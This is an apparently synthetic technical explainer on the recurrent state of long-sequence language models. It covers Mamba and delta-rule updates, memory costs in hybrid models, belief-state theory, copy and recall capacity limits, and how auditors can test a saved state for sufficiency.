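# Recurrent state in long-sequence models: testing it for saturation, drift and sensitivity, reading its contents and monitoring it

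## How a recurrent model keeps a long sequence in a fixed-size state

A recurrent language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size block of numbers. This block is the recurrent state, which some papers call the latent or hidden state. Each token changes the numbers, and the model uses the updated numbers to predict the next token. The state therefore takes up the same amount of memory after a ten-word question as after a 500-page case file.

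That reduces the compute needed for long inputs, and several large open models of 2026 use recurrent layers for about three quarters of their depth. But the state is hard to inspect because training does not label what its numbers represent. It can fill up, drift outside the range it had in training, or lose an old item to a new one, and the model's text may still look normal. Anyone who wants to test for such failures, or judge someone else's test, needs to know how information gets into the state and out again. The explanation starts with attention, the mechanism these layers replace.

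### Attention and its growing cache

A transformer, the standard design for language models since 2017, is a stack of layers. Each attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. At token $t$ the layer takes the inner product of the current query with the key of every token so far, turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights:

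$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t/\sqrt{d})}\; v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. If one old key matches the query far better than the rest, its value gets nearly all the weight, so the layer can fetch a single exact item from far back in the sequence.

The comparisons take far more computation as a text gets longer. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500 of them, and a text ten times as long needs about 50 million, or about a hundred times as many. When a model generates text, the software stores the old keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Dborin (2026) points out in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention* that the cache still grows with the sequence and that the model still has to go through all of it for every new query.

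### The recurrence, with one number

A recurrent layer replaces the cache with an update:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The input at token $t$ is $x_t$, the state is $h_t$ and the output is $y_t$. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ sets how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ sets how the layer computes the output from the state. A layer of this kind is called a state-space model, or SSM.

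Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero, with $A = 0.5$, $B = C = 1$ and inputs 4, 0, 2. The state goes to 4, then 2, then $0.5 \times 2 + 2 = 3$. The third input contributes 2 of that final value, and the first contributes 1, a quarter of what it wrote. This fraction is the first write's retention, the product of the keep factors applied since that write. Retention falls quickly even when each keep factor is close to 1. At a keep factor of 0.99, a write retains 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

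The inputs 0, 0, 3 would also have left the state at 3, so nothing that reads the state afterwards can distinguish the two histories. The limits on a fixed-size memory come from this loss of information.

The coefficients can also vary from token to token. If $A = 1$ and $B = 0$ at the second token, the layer keeps the 4 unchanged. If $A = 0$ at the third, that token's input replaces everything stored before it. Such a layer can hold a name through a page of filler and drop it when a new chapter starts, provided it has learned in training which coefficients to use for each token.

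### How Mamba sets its gate, write and read

Early state-space models used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every position. One of them, S4 (Albert Gu and colleagues, 2021), came out of signal processing. It trained fast and handled very long inputs, but it stored and forgot names by the same rule as filler words. Mamba (Gu and Tri Dao, 2023) made the coefficients depend on the current token. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) credits this selectivity with bringing Mamba up to the modelling quality of transformers. Mamba-2 (2024) is better suited to graphics processors, and Mamba-3 (2026) uses a richer, complex-valued recurrence.

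At each token a Mamba layer works through these steps:

1. From the token's vector it computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a positive step size $\Delta_t$.
2. It computes the gate $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$. The number $A$ is negative and training fixes it once for all tokens, so the gate always falls between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies the old state by the gate and adds the write, $\Delta_t B_t x_t$.
4. It reads the output $C_t h_t$ and adds a direct contribution $D x_t$ from the current input, which bypasses the state.

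The step size $\Delta$ controls both how much of the old state the model keeps and how strongly it writes the current token. With $A = -1$, a token with $\Delta = 0.1$ keeps 90% of the old state and scales its write by 0.1, while a token with $\Delta = 2$ keeps 14% and scales its write by 2. Since the gates multiply, retention over a stretch of text is $\exp(A \sum \Delta_t)$, so twenty tokens at 0.1 erase exactly as much as one token at 2. The original Mamba also gives each input channel several state entries with different values of $A$. At $\Delta = 0.1$, an entry with $A = -16$ keeps only 20% while one with $A = -1$ keeps 90%. A single layer therefore holds both short-lived and long-lived memories, which a test that averages over the whole state cannot distinguish.

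### Storing pairs in a matrix

The other main family of recurrent layers starts from attention. Dborin's derivation begins by dropping the softmax, the function that turns the scores into weights, because its denominator ties each query to all the keys at once. What remains is a plain sum, which can be regrouped:

$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t$$

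The sum in brackets no longer involves the query. It is a matrix $S$ of fixed size, and each token adds one term $v_t k_t^\top$ to it. This is linear attention, and its state works as a lookup table that stores values under keys. Mamba-2 has the same kind of state, with $B_t$ as the key, the input as the value and $C_t$ as the query, except that one gate shrinks the whole matrix before each write.

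The rules give different results when a later token brings a new value for a key already in use, as when a text reports that somebody has moved to another city. If the state holds the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 5) under the key (0, 1), reading with either key returns its value exactly. When a later token brings the value (7, 0) for the first key, the additive rule adds it to the old value. Reading with that key then returns (10, 1), which is neither the old value nor the new one.

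The delta rule looks before it writes. It reads out what the state currently holds under the key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference, scaled by a write strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. Gated DeltaNet, now the most common layer of this kind, first shrinks the old state by a keep factor $\alpha_t$:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta_t\,(\alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top}_{\text{erasing term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top}_{\text{new value}}$$

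With $\beta = 1$ and, where there is a gate, $\alpha = 0.9$, the four rules leave the example in these conditions:

| Update rule | Read at the first key (new value 7, 0) | Read at the second key (old value 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (linear attention) | 10, 1 | 2, 5 |
| Gated additive (Mamba-2) | 9.7, 0.9 | 1.8, 4.5 |
| Delta (DeltaNet) | 7, 0 | 2, 5 |
| Gated delta (Gated DeltaNet) | 7, 0 | 1.8, 4.5 |

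The two keys here are at right angles, but keys in real models overlap, so a write under one key also disturbs what the state holds under others.

Recent variants change how the state forgets. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, gives each coordinate of the key its own keep factor in place of a single $\alpha_t$. The Gated DeltaNet layers of Olmo Hybrid, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), double $\beta_t$ in the erasing term. The ordinary rule multiplies the part of the state along the current key by a factor between 0 and 1, and the doubling extends that range to between −1 and 1. A negative factor flips the sign of that part, and a sign that flips at every event can record whether the number of events so far is odd or even. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues adopted the change because it lets the layer express state-tracking problems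 that transformers cannot, such as following variables through a series of swaps.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives erasing and writing separate controls. It averages 53.11% accuracy on the paper's language and common-sense tasks, compared with 52.07% for Gated DeltaNet. Both models have states of the same size, so the gain comes from the better update rule.

### Why training can run in parallel

Classical recurrent networks passed the state through a nonlinear function at every step, and step 500 had to wait for step 499. The updates above contain no such function. One step has the form $h \mapsto a h + b$, and two steps in a row have that form again:

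$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A processor can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 before it knows $h$, merge steps 3 and 4 at the same time, then merge the two results, and so on. In the simplest version, 4,096 tokens take 12 rounds. This method is called the parallel scan, and Bae and colleagues attribute Mamba's training speed to it. Mamba-2 and the delta-rule layers usually split the sequence into chunks instead, process each chunk with large matrix multiplications, and pass a state only from one chunk to the next.

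All of this works only if the gate and the write strength do not depend on the layer's own state, though they may depend on the current token. The delta rule's correction does depend on the state, but linearly, so it fits the scheme. A layer therefore cannot close its gate in response to its own memory filling up. Higher layers can react indirectly, since their input includes what the layers below have read from their states.

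### What the memory costs

Layers divide their work among heads, parallel units with their own queries, keys and values. A Gated DeltaNet layer with 16 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix, holds 262,144 numbers, which take up 1 MiB in 32-bit form however long the sequence is. An attention layer with 8 key-value heads of width 128 stores 2,048 numbers per token, or 4,096 bytes in 16-bit form. Its stored data reaches 1 MiB at 256 tokens and 1 GiB at 262,144 tokens.

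Almost all current models that use recurrent layers are hybrids that keep a few ordinary attention layers, and these use most of the memory on long sequences. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 Highlights*, a copy of the model card for a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers. Each recurrent layer has 48 value heads of width 128, so its state takes 3 MiB in 32-bit form, and the states of all 48 layers take 144 MiB. The attention layers together add 64 KiB per token in 16-bit form. They use more memory than the recurrent states after 2,304 tokens and reach 16 GiB at the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens. Attention in all 64 layers would need 64 GiB at that length.

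Ai2's hybrid Olmicro 2.7B follows the same pattern. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news item, gives Ai2's estimate of 1.55 GiB at a context of 64,000 tokens, compared with 7.50 GiB if every layer used attention. A fifth of Olmicro's layers use attention, and a fifth of 7.50 GiB is 1.50 GiB, so the recurrent states account for very little of the total.

At moderate lengths, a recurrent model saves proportionally less compute than memory. For models with a billion parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens, Bae and colleagues report that the transformer uses only 18% more compute than Mamba, but its cache takes up 256 MiB, compared with 13.4 MiB for Mamba. Mamba also has more parameters per block, 25 million compared with the transformer's 10 million.

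On short inputs, a recurrent layer can be slower than attention. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its team chose a design for a model that runs inside code editors, where inputs are short and requests arrive one at a time. Every Gated DeltaNet hybrid they timed was substantially slower than pure attention in this setting. The slowdown is partly structural, because the processor has to move the full state matrix through memory at each token, while the KV cache of a short prompt is tiny. Immature software also contributed, and it may improve.

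A recurrent state also makes it harder to reuse work across prompts. If two prompts share their first thousand tokens, a server can cut an existing KV cache at token 1,000 and reuse it. It can't cut a recurrent state this way, because later tokens have already changed every part of it, so the server must have saved a copy at token 1,000. Moonshot AI writes in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that KDA poses new challenges for this kind of caching and that the company contributed its own implementation to the serving software vLLM.

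### Terms for measuring a model

Recurrent and attention layers both read the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer at one token position, and add their output to it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes the residual stream as local to a token and the state as a compression of everything before that token. An auditor of a recurrent model can therefore examine both the residual stream and the state. A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as the language of the text, from a model's internal values. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

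The basic measure of a model's output is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so an average of 2.7 nats gives a perplexity of 14.9, about the uncertainty of an even choice among fifteen tokens. A gap of 0.04 nats between two models means that the better one gave the right token about 4% more probability.

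KL divergence compares two whole distributions, such as a model's predictions before and after somebody edits its state:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero when they agree everywhere. If $p$ gives two tokens 90% and 10% and $q$ gives them 50% each, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.37 nats. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ is 0.51 nats, so anyone reporting a KL figure has to state which distribution came first.

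### Olmo 3 against Olmo Hybrid

Most comparisons between recurrent and attention models don't separate the effect of the design from differences in training data, size and release date. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) compares four hybrids with close non-hybrid counterparts, though none of the pairs is perfectly matched. The hybrids were generally stronger, but most were also released later.

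The cleanest large-scale comparison is between two Ai2 models, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B. Olmo 3 is a transformer. Olmo Hybrid uses nearly the same recipe but replaces three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer.

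At the end of this first stage, the hybrid led in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and on both sets of multiple-choice questions, but trailed in code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). After mid-training, a second stage on selected data, it led in all five areas. These later results are weaker evidence because the team had by then changed the batch size and some of the data recipe, and had merged two separate runs, as it had done for a larger Olmo 3 model. The hybrid stayed slightly behind on two test sets, one of code and one of mathematics, that were not used in developing Olmo 3.

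For long inputs the team used RULER, a benchmark that largely tests whether a model can find items in a long text:

| Model and method of extending the context | 4K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

YaRN rescales the signal that marks each token's position, and DroPE removes that signal. Merrill and colleagues highlight the hybrid's gain of 14.1 points at 64K, but that figure compares a model using YaRN with one using DroPE. When both models use YaRN, the gain is 6 points, and at 4K the hybrid scores 3 points lower than the other model.

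The team replaced sliding-window layers, which attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and both models keep full attention in the remaining quarter of their layers. The result therefore shows that a recurrent state works better than a short window, but not that it works better than full attention in the same place. At 32K tokens, one Gated DeltaNet layer takes 121 times less memory than a full-attention layer, but only 15 times less than the sliding-window layer it replaced. Moonshot's report *Kimi Linear* makes the stronger claim that a KDA hybrid outperforms full attention in fair comparisons on short and long contexts, though the laboratory that designed the layer ran those comparisons.

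Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, measured which tokens the hybrid predicts better, using the same two Olmo models. Its advantage was 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and main verbs, and 0.024 nats on function words. The advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, and it almost disappeared on long passages that repeat earlier text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at recalling which person or object had which attribute, while the transformer was better at supplying the closing bracket or tag to match an earlier opening one. This is roughly what one would expect from the mechanisms, since a running summary helps with what a text is about and a cache helps when the answer appears verbatim in the earlier text.

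Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, tested versions of the pair on tasks that require following a chain of updates and then using the result to look something up. As the chain grew longer, performance on some of these tasks fell much less for the hybrid that reasons in text before answering. They call their results suggestive because they tested few models and tasks.

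*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the share of full-attention layers across several hybrid designs. This had little effect on general language modelling but a large effect on recall. RULER scores were between 0.1 and 0.35 with no full attention, and about 0.42 with full attention alone. With three recurrent layers per attention layer, most designs came close to 0.42 or passed it. Good perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a recurrent memory retains particular facts.

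### Which open models use recurrent layers

Earlier hybrids often had about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. The ratio has since shifted towards attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined seven hybrids from 2026 and found a median of one attention layer in four.

Alibaba's Qwen models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 follow that pattern, combining Gated DeltaNet with attention, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post by the developers of the serving software SGLang. Flash-Next, an early preview of the Qwen4 design, keeps the Gated DeltaNet layers but makes the attention layers sparse, so they attend only to selected blocks of the context.

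The largest case is Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers. Each KDA head keeps one 128 × 128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If every KDA layer uses all 96 heads listed on the card, the full recurrent state holds about 109 million numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, as a further-trained version of K3, which implies that it has the same layers. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that anyone can download it.

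Mamba layers are also still in use. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning combines Mamba-2 with attention, and IBM's Granite 4.0-H has full attention in only four layers (4, 14, 24 and 34).

The newest models are probably the most convenient for practising on a recurrent state. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five hybrids released on 30 November 2026, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with four Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Ai2 published the training data and code along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can study how a state's behaviour develops during training as well as its behaviour in the final model.

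## When a fixed-size state can replace the full past

Two different histories can leave a model in the same state, as in the one-number example. This matters only if the model should make different predictions for them. In statistics, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the prediction is called a sufficient statistic.

### Sufficient statistics

Let $X$ be the past, $S = f(X)$ a summary computed from it, and $Y$ the target, meaning whatever someone wants to predict. The summary is a sufficient statistic for $Y$ if

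$$P(Y \mid S, X) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Someone who knows $S$ then cannot predict $Y$ any better by also looking at $X$. The same condition can be stated using mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the target than the past it was computed from, so $I(Y;S) \le I(Y;X)$, and the summary is sufficient when the two sides are equal. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) uses this form for agents that observe only part of their surroundings.

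Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias $\theta$ ten times and gets seven heads. Every sequence with seven heads has the same probability, $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, so the order of the flips carries no information about the bias. The counts of heads and tails are therefore sufficient for estimating $\theta$ and predicting the eleventh flip. But they give only a 70% probability that the third flip was heads, whereas the full record shows the result. Because sufficiency depends on the target, a claim that a state "captures the context" has no definite meaning unless the target is specified.

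A summary can take far less memory than the full past. Recording a million coin flips takes a million bits, but the number of flips and the number of heads fit into 40 bits.

For a language model, the natural target is all the text still to come. The smallest sufficient summary for that target groups two pasts together exactly when they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. Zhang and colleagues call these groups causal states, a term from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction. Any coarser grouping would merge pasts that lead to different predictions. For the coin, two pasts belong together when they have the same counts of heads and tails, so the number of groups grows without limit as flips continue. A fixed-size state would eventually be too small even for this very simple process, though only after an extremely long time.

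### Belief states

Counts are enough for the coin because its bias never changes. Often the hidden cause does change, and a hidden Markov model describes the simplest case. At each step a process is in one of several hidden states, emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on that state, and then moves to another state or stays. An observer sees only the symbols, and its belief state is the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far.

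Take a machine that is either sound or worn. When sound it makes a good part with probability 0.8, and when worn with probability 0.3. After each part it stays in its present condition with probability 0.9 and changes, through wear or repair, with probability 0.1. An observer who starts at 50% and sees one good part followed by one bad part updates like this:

1. The good part gives the weights $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ for sound and $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ for worn. Divided by their sum, they put the probability of "sound" at 0.727.
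2. The machine may now have changed, so the probability becomes $0.9 \times 0.727 + 0.1 \times 0.273 = 0.682$.
3. The bad part gives the weights $0.682 \times 0.2 = 0.136$ and $0.318 \times 0.7 = 0.223$, and the probability of "sound" falls to 0.380.
4. After another possible change it is 0.404.

The observer needs only the number 0.404 to predict every later part, however long the record so far is. They cannot tell from this number how many good parts the machine has made.

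Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update for any number of hidden states as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief as a row of probabilities, $x$ is the new symbol, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process emits $x$ and moves from state $i$ to state $j$. The numerator is linear in the old belief, so a recurrent layer with a suitable matrix for each token could carry the undivided belief and leave the division to whatever reads the state. Mamba's gates only scale each state entry separately, so a single Mamba layer can't in general do this exactly.

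When the hidden state is continuous, moves by a linear rule and has Gaussian noise, the belief is also Gaussian. Its mean and covariance describe it completely, so the Kalman filter updates only those. For an object with one position and one speed, they consist of five numbers: two means, two variances and one covariance.

### The model's own future and the future of the text

People often run together two claims about a recurrent state, and only one of them is true by construction.

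In a purely recurrent model, the states of all layers, together with any convolution buffers, determine the model's later behaviour. The buffers are needed because Mamba and Gated DeltaNet layers usually pass their input through a short convolution, a weighted mix of the last few tokens, so the software has to store those inputs. Given the same states, buffers and later tokens, the model computes the same probabilities, whatever earlier tokens it read. This would hold even for a useless model that erased its state at every token.

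Whether the state is also enough to predict how the real text continues is a separate, empirical question. For real text, it is at best approximately enough. If an early page names a defendant and later tokens have overwritten that name in the state, the state still determines the model's output, even if the model gives the wrong name.

Training pushes the state towards sufficiency, even though the loss measures only next-token prediction. The loss at token 500 depends on what the state has kept from token 20, so dropping a useful detail raises the loss later. Shai and Marzen's team cite a theorem that a recurrent network which predicts each next token as well as possible must hold all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future. The theorem covers only networks that reach this optimum, which real language models do not. If the smallest sufficient summary is larger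 than the state, training cannot make the state sufficient.

In a hybrid model, the recurrent state alone doesn't determine behaviour, because the attention layers also read the KV cache. Two conversations could leave identical recurrent states but different caches. Recurrent layers above an attention layer receive the information it retrieves from the cache, so the cache also affects how the recurrent state changes later.

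An auditor can check whether a saved state is complete by loading it into a fresh copy of the model and comparing the next-token probabilities with those from the original run. The probabilities should match up to rounding for a pure recurrent model, but for a hybrid they should match only if the auditor also restores the attention cache.

### Do trained networks hold belief states?

The experiments use small networks and artificial data because researchers must know the true belief to check a network's state against it.

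Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from Mess3, one of the processes they studied. Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols, and the possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the true beliefs. The fractal appeared in the map's output, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the fitting procedure.

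Their other main process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a model that only had to predict the next token could discard it at that point, but it would need the first bit to predict the third. The transformer kept such distinctions. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. No single layer held the whole belief, and the map worked only on all layers together, so failing to find the belief in one layer does not show that the model lacks it.

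The same geometry appears in recurrent networks. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and older recurrent networks (vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs) on Mess3 and on two processes that no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate. A belief made up of a few numbers is still enough to predict those two processes if the numbers don't have to be probabilities of hidden states. For both the transformer and the LSTM, the angles between decoded beliefs matched the true angles with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00. An approximation based only on the last three symbols fitted much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.36 to 0.88 depending on the process and network. Networks with random weights did not show the geometry.

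Real text involves many hidden facts at once, and a joint belief about all of them would be huge. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens. The joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. A transformer ended up with 95% of its variation in 11 dimensions, and narrow vanilla RNNs gave nearly the same result. Wider vanilla RNNs spread their variation over more dimensions, and LSTMs did so at smaller widths. A linear map could still recover all five beliefs from every network tested.

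The team then replaced 20% of the tokens with random ones. This makes the five beliefs depend on one another, so separate beliefs no longer suffice. The transformer still stayed close to the compact form. A network may therefore learn a summary that is smaller than a sufficient one, at least when the lost information matters little.

What a network keeps in its state also depends on its training target. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five kinds of recurrent network by reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In one task, the agent sees at the start of a corridor whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and must remember this for 50 steps. The belief in this task contains 6.67 bits of information. The best agents' states carried about 6.5 bits of it, and no agent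 with less than 5 bits reached the maximum reward. When the researchers added variables that did not affect the reward, the states' information about them fell during training. The networks were learning to drop information that was irrelevant to their target, so a state that suffices for one task may be useless to an auditor asking about something else.

None of these experiments used Mamba or a delta-rule layer. The closest evidence for Mamba comes from Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*. They gave a one-layer Mamba-2 sequences in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it, with new probabilities for every sequence. The best prediction then depends only on counts. If the current token has occurred $n$ times before and token $j$ came next $n_j$ times, then for two possible tokens the best estimate is

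$$P(j) = \frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ describes how the probabilities vary between sequences and is 1 in the simplest case. Mamba's predictions matched this rule closely. In a simplified version of the layer, the gate had settled near 1, so no count faded, and the read vector for each token picked out only the transitions that start from that token. The team also proved that the simplified layer can implement the rule exactly.

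This is the coin example in a real recurrent layer, and it loses the same kind of information. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 contain the same transitions equally often. After either one, the rule gives the next token a 75% chance of being 1. If a layer stores only these counts, we cannot tell from its state whether the third token was 0 or 1.

When Bondaschi and colleagues added a token that signals a new set of probabilities, the trained model's gate dropped to zero at that token and erased the old counts. The model also needs the convolution, because a transition involves two tokens and each write to the state has to contain both. If each token depends on the last $k$ tokens, the convolution has to span at least $k+1$ tokens. They also proved that any recurrent model that tracks the best estimate for sequences with a two-token vocabulary needs a state whose size in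 bits doubles with each additional token of dependence.

### How long a text a state can copy

Copying is the hardest task for a summary of the past because it requires every detail. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length and that any model with a fixed-size state cannot. They also found that pretrained transformers are far better than state-space models at copying text and retrieving information from it. In the Olmo comparison, too, the hybrid's advantage nearly disappeared on passages that repeat earlier text.

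The limit follows from counting. A state of $M$ numbers with $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{bM}$ different values. There are $V^n$ strings of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ words. If there are more strings than states, two different strings must lead to the same state, and the model will get at least one of them wrong. Copying every string of length $n$ therefore requires

$$V^n \le 2^{bM}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \le \frac{bM}{\log_2 V}$$

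The 16-head Gated DeltaNet layer from the memory comparison holds 262,144 numbers, or 8.39 million bits at 32 bits each. A token from a 50,000-word vocabulary takes 15.6 bits, so the layer can hold at most about 537,000 tokens. Few of each number's 32 bits are likely to survive further updates and a noisy readout. If only 4 bits per number are usable, the limit is about 67,000 tokens.

Beyond the limit, each extra random token reduces the largest possible share of correctly copied strings by a factor of 50,000. Ordinary text is more predictable, so a perfect compressor could fit several times as much of it into the state, but nobody has shown a recurrent layer that compresses nearly that well.

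### Why recall gives out much earlier

A more realistic task is to look up one fact among many. In associative recall, the model reads a list of key-value pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7, followed by one of the keys, and has to supply its value. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how a simplified Mamba layer solves this task and how many facts it can hold in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*.

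Their layer has no gates, so its state is the additive table of keys and values from the section on linear attention. Reading with the key of fact $m$ returns

$$S\,k_m = v_m + \sum_{n \ne m} v_n\,(k_n^\top k_m)$$

The sum would be zero if all keys were at right angles. But at most 128 keys of length $N = 128$ can all be at right angles to each other, and the vocabulary has thousands of keys. The layer therefore uses keys that are only nearly at right angles, so each of the other stored facts adds a small error to the answer.

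The size of the leak determines the capacity. Two random directions in $N$ dimensions have an inner product of roughly $1/\sqrt N$. The layer then compares the returned vector with the vector of every word in the vocabulary, and in a space of $D$ dimensions an unrelated value overlaps with any given word by roughly $1/\sqrt D$. So each unrelated fact adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{ND}$ to each word's score. The errors have random signs, and those of $N_f$ facts add up to about $\sigma = \sqrt{N_f/(ND)}$. The right word scores about 1, while the luckiest of the $V$ wrong words scores about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln V}$. With a small correction to $\sigma$, the probability of a correct answer is

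$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This layer's state has $2ND$ numbers, so $D = 1{,}024$ and $N = 128$ again give 262,144. For a vocabulary of 50,000 the formula predicts:

| Facts in the text | Predicted recall |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | over 99.9% |
| 3,200 | 95% |
| 6,400 | 43% |
| 12,800 | 7% |

Half the vocabulary serves as values in this task, so one value takes 14.6 bits. At 4 usable bits per number, the state could have enough bits for about 72,000 values, over twenty times as many as the layer can recall at 95%. Koren and colleagues used this kind of counting to prove a lower bound on the state that any fixed-size recurrent model needs. The bound grows in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The state their simplified layer needs grows in the same way,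 so the layer's scaling is close to the best possible, but the constant factor is large.

Trained networks followed the predicted curve well in small tests with 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024. In larger tests, with up to 1,000 facts and 50,000 words, accuracy fell somewhat faster with vocabulary size than predicted. The full Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinear parts, followed the same curve if the team halved the weight of each fact, a constant they fitted rather than derived. They reported the best of several training runs at each size because they wanted to know how much a layer can hold, so a typical run may do worse.

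The 3,200 facts in the table are therefore an estimate for an idealised layer trained only for recall. In a language model, the state also has to carry topic, grammar and other information, and its gates fade old writes. The delta rule removes some of the interference, but the team left DeltaNet to future work. They tested pretrained Mamba-2 models of 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random keys and five-digit values. At every model size, recall fell as the lists grew, and the largest model did best. A model can also miss a fact while its state still has room, so a wrong answer alone doesn't prove that the state was full.

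The most useful finding for an auditor is that the model's own weights can reveal the facts stored in the state, with no probe to train. The raw state matrix looks random, but Koren and colleagues multiplied it on one side by the weights that turn words into queries and on the other by the weights that turn the layer's output into word scores. This is equivalent to running every possible query at once, and it produces a table with a row for every possible value and a column for every possible key, where the stored facts appear as large entries. So far this works for a simplified linear layer trained on the recall task. A deep language model will be harder to read because its layers rewrite each other's inputs.

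### Testing a state for sufficiency

An experiment can test whether a state meets this definition. If the state suffices for a target, adding the raw history to it should not improve the prediction of that target.

The tester picks a target, such as the city where the text last placed a certain person, and saves the recurrent state at a fixed point in many texts. One predictor gets only the state. Another gets the state and the text up to that point. Both train on the same examples, and the tester compares their losses on texts that neither has seen:

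$$\text{gap} = L(\text{state}) - L(\text{state and history})$$

If both predictors are optimal, the gap equals the information about the target that is in the history but not in the state. For the coin with seven heads in ten flips, the gap is zero when the target is the next flip. When the target is the third of the ten flips, the gap is 0.61 nats, because the full record includes that flip's result, while the counts only give a 70% probability of heads.

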